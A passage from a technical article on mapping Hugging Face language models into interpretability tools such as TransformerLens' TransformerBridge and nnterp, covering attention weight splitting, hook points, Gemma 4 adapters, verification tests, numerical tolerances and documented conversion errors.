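W_Q, W_K, W_V = einops.rearrange(query_key_value, "(n qkv h) m -> qkv n m h", qkv=3, n=12)
```

In Pythia-160m, head 3's query, key and value weights are therefore next to each other, in rows 576 to 767. The biases need the same grouping.

Suppose a developer transposed GPT-NeoX's matrix correctly but then cut it into thirds, as for GPT-2. In the two-head example, the heads would get:

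| | Used as query | Used as key | Used as value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 0 | $q^0$ | $v^0$ | $k^1$ |
| Head 1 | $k^0$ | $q^1$ | $v^1$ |

Head 0 would compare its queries with its own values and then average head 1's keys. Every tensor has the right shape, so Python raises no error. In Pythia-160m, only head 0's queries and head 11's values would be correct.

If the forward pass uses the wrong split, the logits are wrong for every prompt, even one with a single token. A mistake only in the conversion rules is harder to notice, because an unprocessed bridge can still return the right logits while `W_Q` returns the wrong matrices.

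A new adapter shouldn't rely on `_enable_ht_attention`, an older helper in the adapter base class that appears to handle both layouts. The April code calls one function to split GPT-NeoX's matrix and another to reshape separate projections, but the base class defines neither function.

### Hook points inside attention

When TransformerBridge loads a model, it replaces Hugging Face's modules with its own components, each of which keeps the module it replaced. For example, when a Hugging Face block calls its MLP, the call goes to the bridge's component, which runs `hook_in` on the input, passes the result to the original MLP and runs `hook_out` on the output.

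Wrapping modules in this way is enough for `q_proj` because it is a module, and the bridge only has to reshape its output by head. It isn't enough for the rotated queries or the attention scores, which are local variables in Hugging Face's attention function. GPT-2's separate queries, keys and values are also local variables, because a single module, `c_attn`, computes all three together and its output is split afterwards.

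For Llama-style models, the bridge's attention component calls the wrapped projections and computes the rest of the attention operation itself. For GPT-2, it first splits `c_attn` into three linear components.

The clearest evidence that this code produces the model's actual output is that errors in it changed the logits. The ERNIE 4.5 pairing error could not have done so if Hugging Face's attention had still been running. Microsoft's BitNet has an extra norm between the heads' weighted values and the output matrix, and according to the commit notes on GitCode, the logits were off by hundreds without it. The developers had to add a new method, `_pre_output_projection`, so that an adapter could insert a step there.

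Recomputing doesn't have to reduce accuracy. GLM, a model family from Z.ai, uses the same code with adjacent pairing, and according to the notes, the logits for glm-edge-1.5b-chat exactly match Hugging Face's.

Other adapters leave attention to Hugging Face's code. Meta's Llama 4 has some layers without rotary embeddings, rescales queries and keys after the rotation, and divides the text into chunks for its attention mask. Its adapter sets `maintain_native_attention` instead of reproducing these features. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures.gemma3n module* leaves all of the arithmetic to Hugging Face for Gemma 3n, Google's model for phones and laptops. The bridge separates the model's modules only to attach hooks. A researcher can still edit the output of a separate query projection in such a model, because Hugging Face's code uses whatever the component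 returns. However, the researcher can't access the attention scores.

The adapter's writer faces a similar choice for the norms. By default, the bridge computes them with its own formula. NVIDIA's Nemotron models store each scale minus one, so a stored 0.1 means a scale of 1.1. The bridge's formula would multiply by 0.1 instead, making that coordinate 11 times too small. The Nemotron and Gemma 3 adapters both set `use_native_layernorm_autograd`, which calls the original norm.

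| Part of the model | Code that runs by default | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Order of operations in a block | Hugging Face's | Falcon's in-place addition |
| Attention in Llama-style and GPT-2-style models | The bridge's | Adapters with `maintain_native_attention` |
| Norms | The bridge's | Adapters with `use_native_layernorm_autograd` |
| MLPs | Hugging Face's | Fused gate matrices; any MLP after weight processing |
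| Mixture-of-experts layers | Hugging Face's | – |

The bridge therefore keeps the native weights and overall structure, but it often doesn't use the native code for attention, the part that many researchers most want to study. Searching a model's adapter for the two settings in the table shows which code the model uses.

### Gemma 4

Google's Gemma 4 is difficult to map because its layers are not all alike, and the models in the family differ in which modules they have. fairseq2, Meta's library for sequence models, lists most of its features. They affect a mapping as follows:

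| Feature | Consequence for an adapter |
|---|---|
| Different rotary settings for sliding-window and full-attention layers | Each layer needs its own angles |
| Layers that reuse an earlier layer's keys and values (E2B and E4B) | These layers have no `k_proj` or `v_proj` |
| Layers that use one projection for both keys and values | These layers have no `v_proj` |
| Normalization of each head's values | The bridge's attention code had no such step |
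| Per-layer embeddings | Some models have extra modules in every block |
| Mixture of experts (26B-A4B) | Only this model has a router and experts |

Two of these features also change how to interpret an experiment. If layer 20 reuses layer 14's keys, editing the shared keys changes the attention patterns of both layers. Because the model normalizes the values, doubling a value projection's output has no effect, and $W_V^hW_O^h$ gives a head's output only up to a factor that varies by token.

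Per-layer embeddings give each block its own vector for every token. A single table stores these vectors side by side. For example, in a model with 30 layers and 256 numbers per layer, a token's row would have 7,680 numbers, which the model multiplies by $\sqrt{256} = 16$ and cuts into 30 vectors. It combines these with a projection of the token's ordinary embedding. Each block adds the result to the residual stream, so attention and MLP outputs alone do not account for the whole change across a block. *[Gemma4] Add docstrings for Per-Layer Embeddings (PLE) pipeline* documents this system in Hugging Face's transformers library because other projects found it hard to reproduce.

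#### Two attempts at an adapter

In pull request 1385, huseyincavusbi, in *Feat/gemma4 adapters*, proposed a single adapter for the E2B, E4B, 26B-A4B and 31B models. It reads the config and adds the experts, per-layer embeddings or key and value projections only where the model has them. (NVIDIA's converter for its Megatron training software, NVIDIA's *bridge.models.gemma.gemma4 bridge*, instead has separate functions for the dense and mixture-of-experts models.)

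The first version changed three files that other adapters share:

- **The rotary attention component.** It normalized values after splitting them into heads, saved the rotated keys and values for later layers, and called Hugging Face's attention in layers without their own key and value projections.
- **The main bridge class.** A new option, `use_native_generate`, made the bridge generate text with Hugging Face's own function and SDPA, because eager attention failed with a mismatch in the size of the cache.
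- **The benchmark code.** Gemma 4 has a list of two end-of-text tokens, where the code expected one.

Another contributor, punishell, had meanwhile opened pull request 1377, which used Hugging Face's code for all of Gemma 4's attention computation. It added a block component, `DelegatedAttentionBlockBridge`, and marked the modules that some layers lack as optional. According to the pull request's notes, copying an older Gemma adapter can cause an error because Gemma 1 to 3 add one to each stored norm scale, but Gemma 4 doesn't.

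Larson reviewed both and suggested combining them. By June 22, 2026, huseyincavusbi had rebuilt the adapter on punishell's component, removed `use_native_generate` and added support for images. Work on the hardest architecture therefore moved the design towards wrapping, after an attempt to extend the bridge's own attention code.

Larson then noticed from the logs that the 31B model fell into loops, repeating "expensive and expensive" or "image image image" on simple prompts. He asked for the same prompts to be run on Hugging Face's version. Coherent text would mean that the bridge had a bug, perhaps in its rotary embedding or softcapping, while the same looping would mean that the generation settings were the cause. The earlier checks on the two largest models couldn't be used to tell which, because they had been run without a Hugging Face model for comparison. There was better evidence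 for the smallest model, which had passed the full comparison in punishell's version. The pull request was still open at that point.

### nnterp's RenameConfig

nnterp asks much less of the developer. Suppose a new model calls its main module `decoder`, its list of layers `stack`, and so on. A `RenameConfig` for it takes a few lines:

```python
from nnterp import StandardizedTransformer
from nnterp.rename_utils import RenameConfig

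model = StandardizedTransformer(
    "my-org/my-model",
    rename_config=RenameConfig(
        model_name="decoder",
        layers_name="stack",
        attn_name="mixer",
        mlp_name="ffn",
        ln_final_name="norm_out",
        lm_head_name="head",
    ),
)
```

An nnterp adapter has no weight rules, norm types or head counts, because nnterp does not reshape weights or recompute anything. Most of the difficulties with Gemma 4 would not arise, since nnterp does not look up separate key and value projections.

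These six names are enough for experiments on the residual stream or on the outputs of whole layers, so a full adapter is unnecessary. Experiments on single heads would still need model-specific code.

### Drafting adapters with Claude

The Claude tool that Larson was building in April became a command for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A user types `/add-model-support` followed by the name of a Hugging Face repository. According to TransformerLens, the agent then follows written instructions for choosing a starting adapter, handling registration, and testing that the logits match Hugging Face's. Users of other coding agents can give them the same instructions. The project revised the instructions after two end-to-end trials, according to the commit notes in TransformerLens.

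Some of the rules address familiar weaknesses of coding agents. They forbid the agent from inventing test results, skipping a failing test, or dismissing a numerical difference as rounding error without evidence.

The summer's large batch of adapters, with Claude Fable 5 as co-author, shows that a model can do much of this work, though it is unclear from the notes whether the new command produced them. Several entries describe careful testing. For FalconMamba, which has an extra norm inside each layer, hiding that norm's setting raised the error from about 0.0000002 to more than 0.001, which showed that the test could detect a missing norm. When the translation model M2M100 scored only 38.6 for text quality, a comparison found that Hugging Face's version generated exactly the same tokens. The score was low because the benchmark hadn't specified the output language.

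The evidence for Llama 4 is weaker. The small public checkpoint contained uninitialized expert weights, so even Hugging Face's code returned no valid numbers. The test replaced those weights with random ones, and the bridge passed. A test with random weights can catch a wrong name, a bad split or a missing step, but it can't show whether a trained Llama 4 still writes coherent text on the bridge. Meta has not released a full-size, text-only checkpoint that could be used to check this.

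## Checking that the mapped model matches the original

A mapped model can be wrong in three ways. Its outputs may differ from the original's, a hook point may return a different activation from the one its name describes, or an edit at a hook point may not have the effect it should.

Matching logits show that the mapped model produces the same output as the original, but not that its hook points are labeled correctly. Suppose an adapter maps `attn.q` to `k_proj` and `attn.k` to `q_proj` by mistake, and leaves the attention calculation to Hugging Face's code. The logits match exactly because the hook points pass every activation through unchanged, but `attn.q.hook_out` now returns keys. In a model without grouped-query attention, keys and queries have the same shape, so the shape doesn't reveal the mistake. A researcher who edits the "query" of token 4 to change what it attends to would instead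 change which tokens attend to it.

### The tests in order

#### Compare the logits in 32-bit precision

```python
hf_model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
    name, attn_implementation="eager", dtype=torch.float32
)
bridge = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers(name, device="cpu")
tokens = bridge.to_tokens(prompt)
with torch.no_grad():
    baseline = bridge(tokens)
    difference = (baseline - hf_model(tokens).logits).abs()
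print(difference.amax(dim=(0, 2)))       # largest error at each position
```

The original has to be a separate copy, because the bridge replaces modules inside the model it wraps. On Macs, running on the CPU avoids another source of error. According to TransformerLens' *Tests*, the library doesn't use Apple's GPU backend unless the user sets an environment variable, because results there can silently diverge.

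Both models should receive the same token ids, since an extra beginning-of-text token in one of them would shift every position by one. The ids themselves also need checking. Qwen2.5-VL's tokenizer has no beginning-of-text token, and the bridge at first inserted an end-of-turn marker in its place. According to TransformerLens's commit notes, the 3B model generated nothing until the developers fixed this. A logit comparison on those ids would have passed, because both models would have received the same wrong marker.

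The code prints one number per position because the pattern of errors can help identify the mistake. For example, a wrong rotary base gives no error at the first token and larger errors at later positions. The prompt should be longer than any sliding window in the model.

Some projects use other measures than the largest difference. Modular's *logit comparison* uses the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions,

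$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p_t \log \frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

after adding a little probability to every token to avoid division by zero. This measure ignores a constant added to all logits, so it also works on a model with a centred unembedding. NVIDIA's *Compare* documents a test for protein language models that uses the cosine similarity of logits and hidden states. Cosine similarity ignores scale. If a mapping forgot Cohere's factor of 1/16, the logits would be 16 times too large and the similarity would still be a perfect 1.

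#### Find the first layer that differs

If the logits disagree, the next step is to compare the residual stream before each block:

```python
states = hf_model(tokens, output_hidden_states=True).hidden_states
_, cache = bridge.run_with_cache(tokens)
for i in range(bridge.cfg.n_layers):
    error = (cache[f"blocks.{i}.hook_in"] - states[i]).abs().max()
    print(i, error / states[i].abs().max())
```

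If the error jumps at block 7, the fault is in block 6. (Hugging Face usually returns one more state than there are blocks. The last one comes after the final norm, so the loop leaves it out.)

The size of the jump can identify the cause. RWKV, a recurrent language model, rescales its weights by a power of two that increases every few layers, and its forward pass compensates. When the TransformerLens developers turned off the rescaling in only one of the two models, the streams differed by a factor of exactly 2 from layer 6 onwards.

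Sometimes the streams agree through the final norm and only the logits differ. This happens with several small test checkpoints of GLM-4V, a vision-language model. They contain no unembedding matrix, so Hugging Face fills it with new random numbers on every load. Loading the original twice and comparing the two copies' logits reveals the problem.

#### Check the shapes

The shapes at each hook point should match those in the first section's table. The test prompts should make every axis a different length. With one 12-token prompt, GPT-2's queries have shape [1, 12, 12, 64], so a mapping that swapped positions and heads would still pass the shape check. With two seven-token prompts, the correct shape is [2, 7, 12, 64], and swapping those axes would change it.

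#### Replace each activation with itself

```python
def same(x, hook):
    return x.clone()

for hook_name in cache.keys():
    logits = bridge.run_with_hooks(tokens, fwd_hooks=[(hook_name, same)])
    if not torch.equal(logits, baseline):
        print(hook_name)
```

On a CPU, the mapped model's logits should match the original's to the last digit, because both models do the same arithmetic on the same numbers. Comparing the logits also tests the conversion back from the standard form. If the bridge splits a tensor into heads for the researcher but reassembles them in a different order, the researcher can read the values correctly but can't write changes back correctly.

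A hook point that never fires is missing from the cache, so the loop skips it. The check should also compare the names in the cache with the list of expected names.

#### Replace it with zeros

The previous test would also pass if a library ignored the returned tensor. Returning zeros instead should change the output, so it would reveal this error. It wouldn't reveal the swapped queries and keys, because setting either to zero makes all scores zero, and every token then attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens.

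It is therefore better to predict a specific effect and check for it. Setting the query of one token to zero should change only that token's row of the attention pattern:

```python
saved = {}

def zero_token_3(q, hook):
    q = q.clone()
    q[:, 3] = 0
    return q

def save(pattern, hook):
    saved["pattern"] = pattern.clone()

bridge.run_with_hooks(tokens, fwd_hooks=[
    ("blocks.5.attn.q.hook_out", zero_token_3),
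    ("blocks.5.attn.hook_pattern", save),
])
change = (saved["pattern"] - cache["blocks.5.attn.hook_pattern"]).abs()
print(change.amax(dim=(0, 1, 3)))        # one number per query position
```

Only position 3 should change. If the hook point holds keys, the later positions will change too, because they can all attend to token 3.

### Rounding and tolerances

Two correct implementations rarely give identical logits, because computers round after every addition. In float16, the numbers just above 2,048 are 2 apart, so

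$$(2048 + 1) + 1 = 2048, \qquad 2048 + (1 + 1) = 2050$$

In the first sum, each 1 disappears in rounding. A matrix multiplication adds thousands of products, and different kernels add them in different orders.

A single implementation can give different outputs for the same input. The TransformerLens developers tested a tiny version of IBM's Bamba model with random weights and found that attention outputs in Hugging Face's own code differed by up to 0.019 depending on whether the code reused cached values. At one position, the model's two most likely next tokens were only 0.0027 apart, so the bridge and Hugging Face's text generator produced different tokens there, even though the bridge's output was identical to that of the model it wrapped. Generated text is therefore a poor test of a mapping, because a different token at one near tie can change all the text that follows.

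How much error to accept depends on the number format:

| Format | Gap between neighbouring numbers near 20 | PyTorch's default tolerance for a value of 20 | Reasonable limit for a model's logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 0.000002 | 0.00004 | 0.001 |
| float16 | 0.016 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| bfloat16 | 0.125 | 0.32 | 0.5 |

The third column gives the defaults of PyTorch's `assert_close` function, which are strict for a whole model because rounding errors build up over many layers. A script in *Santa Coder*, a GitHub thread on a TransformerLens model, compares the residual streams with these defaults and falls back to a tolerance of 0.001. The limits for the two half-precision formats are rules of thumb based on the gaps, not published thresholds.

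In float32, good mappings differ from the original by much less than the limit. TransformerLens reports a difference of exactly zero for many adapters and 0.00002 for Meta's Blenderbot. For single components, TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.benchmarks.component_benchmark module* sets both the absolute and the relative tolerance to 0.0001. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.benchmarks.utils module* compares sets of activations with an absolute tolerance of 0.00001 and no relative tolerance by default. The lack of a relative tolerance matters for large activations. Neighbouring float32 numbers near 2,000 are 0.0001 apart, so a coordinate of that size would fail unless it matched exactly.

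Fixed accuracy tolerances work badly in bfloat16. PyTorch's developers had to raise one after a change in attention code made a document-classification model fail its accuracy check. According to PyTorch's *change LayoutLMForSequenceClassification inference accuracy tolerance*, the failure occurred only in bfloat16, and even the plain version of the attention function could cause it.

A float32 baseline removes the need to guess a limit. The documentation for AWS Neuron, Amazon's software for its own AI chips, describes a three-way comparison of this kind for separating bugs from bfloat16 noise. To check a mapping this way, one runs the original in float32 as the baseline, then runs both models in bfloat16 and compares their logits with it. If the original's bfloat16 logits differ from the baseline by up to 0.20, rounding explains a difference of up to 0.22 for the mapped model, but a difference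 of 2 means the mapped model has a bug. In mixture-of-experts models, a few tokens can still exceed any limit because rounding changes which experts process them.

### The TransformerBridge verification suite

TransformerLens runs a set of benchmarks on its adapters. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.benchmarks.main_benchmark module* describes four standard phases:

| Phase | What it compares |
|---|---|
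| 1 | The unprocessed bridge with the Hugging Face model |
| 2 | The unprocessed bridge with an unprocessed HookedTransformer |
| 3 | The bridge in compatibility mode with a processed HookedTransformer |
| 4 | Text from the bridge with what GPT-2 Medium would predict |

Phase 1 includes tests that give both versions of a single component the same input, so an error in one layer can't affect the result for the next. Phases 2 and 3 also test hooks, caches and gradients, and they convert both models to float32 to compare logits. Two optional phases test weight processing in more detail, and a seventh phase covers models that accept images.

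Phase 4 scores text by its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable it is. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so the score can miss loops like those Larson found in Gemma 4 by reading the logs. A working model can also score low. Microsoft's Florence-2 scored 0 because it stops immediately on ordinary text prompts, although it captions images correctly on the bridge. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Models* notes that the scores apply only to English.

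Most inner hook points have no counterpart in Hugging Face's code, so only the comparison with HookedTransformer provides much of a check on what they return. That comparison isn't possible for architectures that HookedTransformer never supported, and some of the remaining hook tests are weak. For hook points that are off by default, TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.benchmarks.hook_registration* module turns each option on and checks that at least one layer captured something, but not that the captured activation is the right one.

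#### How many models have passed

Larson announced support for 9,000 models in April 2026 but did not say how many were verified. A round of tests in July raised the number of verified models from 1,066 to 1,109. If no model lost its verified status between the announcement and those tests, at most 1,066 of the 9,000, or about 12%, were verified in April.

TransformerLens can list a model without testing it, but verifying one takes a lot of work. By default, the `transformer_lens.tools.model_registry.verify_models` module selects the 10 most downloaded unverified models of each architecture. Comparing a model with the Hugging Face version requires two copies in memory, which take up 56 GB for a model with 7 billion parameters in float32. The July round was limited to models of up to about 10 billion parameters and verified 46 of the 67 it attempted.

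A model can be verified without a perfect score or without going through every phase. LG's EXAONE 4.0 1.2B counts as verified with scores of 92.3 out of 100 in phase 2 and 67.4 in phase 4. Adapters can skip phases that don't suit them. The developers have added a provisional status for models tested without the Hugging Face original, such as the two largest Gemma 4 models.

Users can look up the current totals with a function from TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.tools.model_registry.api module*:

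```python
from transformer_lens.tools.model_registry.api import get_registry_stats

stats = get_registry_stats()
print(stats["total_verified"], "of", stats["total_supported_models"])
```

### nnterp's checks and the change in Transformers 4.54

nnterp runs four checks every time it loads a model:

1. Module outputs have the expected shapes.
2. Each row of attention probabilities sums to one, if the user has enabled them.
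3. Interventions change the output.
4. Skipping layers preserves causality, which presumably means that no token's output comes to depend on later tokens.

Users can run the full test suite on their own models with `python -m nnterp run_tests`.

Dumas describes these as sanity checks that don't guarantee correctness, and warns that subtle errors in identifying modules or reading attention probabilities may remain. For example, if a `RenameConfig` swapped the attention layer and the MLP, both would still return tensors of shape [batch, pos, d_model], and editing either would still change the output. The model could well pass every check if attention probabilities were turned off.

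The checks proved useful when Hugging Face released version 4.54 of Transformers. Until then, a Llama or Qwen layer had returned a tuple with the residual stream as its first element, so researchers wrote `output[0]` to get the stream. From 4.54 on, the layer returned the stream itself. PyTorch tensors also accept `[0]`, which selects the first prompt in the batch, so the old code kept running with a different meaning:

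| Code | Before 4.54 | From 4.54 |
|---|---|---|
| `output[0]` | The whole stream, [batch, pos, d_model] | The first prompt's stream, [pos, d_model] |
| `output[0][:, -1]` | The last token of every prompt, [batch, d_model] | The last coordinate of every token in the first prompt, [pos] |
| `output[0][:] += v` | Adds `v` to every prompt | Adds `v` to the first prompt only |

If a researcher tested a steering vector (a direction added to the stream to change the model's behaviour) on batches of 10 prompts after the update, the vector would affect only one prompt in each batch. Its average effect would look about a tenth as large as before, and she might conclude that the vector is weak. Testing a single prompt would not reveal the problem, because the third line of the table does the same thing in both versions when there is only one prompt.

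According to Dumas, the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments, though he doesn't name any. nnterp's validation detected it on the first day, probably through the shape check, because `output[0]` now has two axes instead of the expected three. nnterp's own accessors, such as `layers_output[5]`, avoid the problem. Other code can test whether the output is a tuple before indexing it.

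### Documented errors and their size

The commit notes in TransformerLens give the size of several errors in the bridge's own arithmetic. The developers measured most of them in 32-bit precision, where rounding can't explain errors this large:

| Model | Cause | Error |
|---|---|---|
| BitNet | Missing norm before the output matrix | Hundreds of logits |
| AFMoE (Arcee's Trinity-Nano) | Norm folding in blocks with norms after each layer | Up to 30.1 logits |
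| ERNIE 4.5 | Wrong rotary pairing | Up to 13.6 logits |
| VaultGemma | Compatibility mode, exact cause not found | 9.6 logits |
| StarCoder2 | Wrong head count for key and value biases | 0.032 in log probability |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Ignored setting for rotary pairing | 0.005 in one component |

Trinity-Nano passed phases 1, 2 and 4, and only its processed weights were wrong. With those weights, its loss on a test text was 10.87 instead of 2.34, so the probability it gave the correct next token was, on geometric average, about 1/5,000 of what it should have been. An earlier test on a tiny random model of the same architecture had missed the error. This may be because newly created norms usually have a scale of 1 everywhere, and folding a scale of 1 changes nothing. Random test models should therefore have random norm scales too.

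StarCoder2 scored 100 in phase 3 despite its error. The only benchmarks that compared logits in compatibility mode needed a HookedTransformer as reference, and the developers had run that round without one. A code review found the error instead. After the fix, the difference fell to 0.0000005.

TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* says that if a model matches Hugging Face with `no_processing=True` but not with the default settings, the fault is in the weight processing. This rule is useful, but VaultGemma, a Google model trained with privacy protection, is an exception. Its logits were wrong even with every processing step off and all weights unchanged, so the fault must be in the forward pass that compatibility mode uses. The developers have excluded the model from phase 3.

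### Symptoms and likely causes

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Logits are wrong even for a one-token prompt | Wrong QKV split, missing norm or wrong activation function | Compare the stream layer by layer |
| The first token is right and errors grow with distance | Wrong rotary base or pairing | Print the error at each position of a long prompt |
| Errors start at a fixed prompt length | Wrong sliding window or rotary table | Use prompts just below and above that length |
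| All logits at a position are off by the same amount | Centred unembedding | Compare log probabilities |
| The stream is off by a constant factor from some layer on | One model applies a scaling step and the other doesn't | Divide one stream by the other |
| Only the logits differ, and they change with each load | Checkpoint without an unembedding matrix | Load the original twice and compare |
| The same prompt gives different logits each time | Active dropout | Call `eval()` and run the prompt twice |
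| Only a few tokens in a mixture-of-experts model are wrong | Near ties between experts | Compare the chosen experts in float32 |
| Only compatibility mode gives wrong probabilities | A weight-processing step that doesn't suit the model | Switch the steps on one at a time |
| A verified model doesn't match the original | Different precision or attention code | Load both with the same settings |
| Replacing an activation with itself changes the logits | Wrong reshaping on the way back | Compare the tensor before and after the hook point |
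| Replacing an activation with zeros changes nothing | The model doesn't use the tensor at that hook point | Check the next activation in the forward pass |
| An edit affects only the first prompt in a batch | Code that expects a tuple gets a tensor | Run two copies of one prompt and compare their logits |
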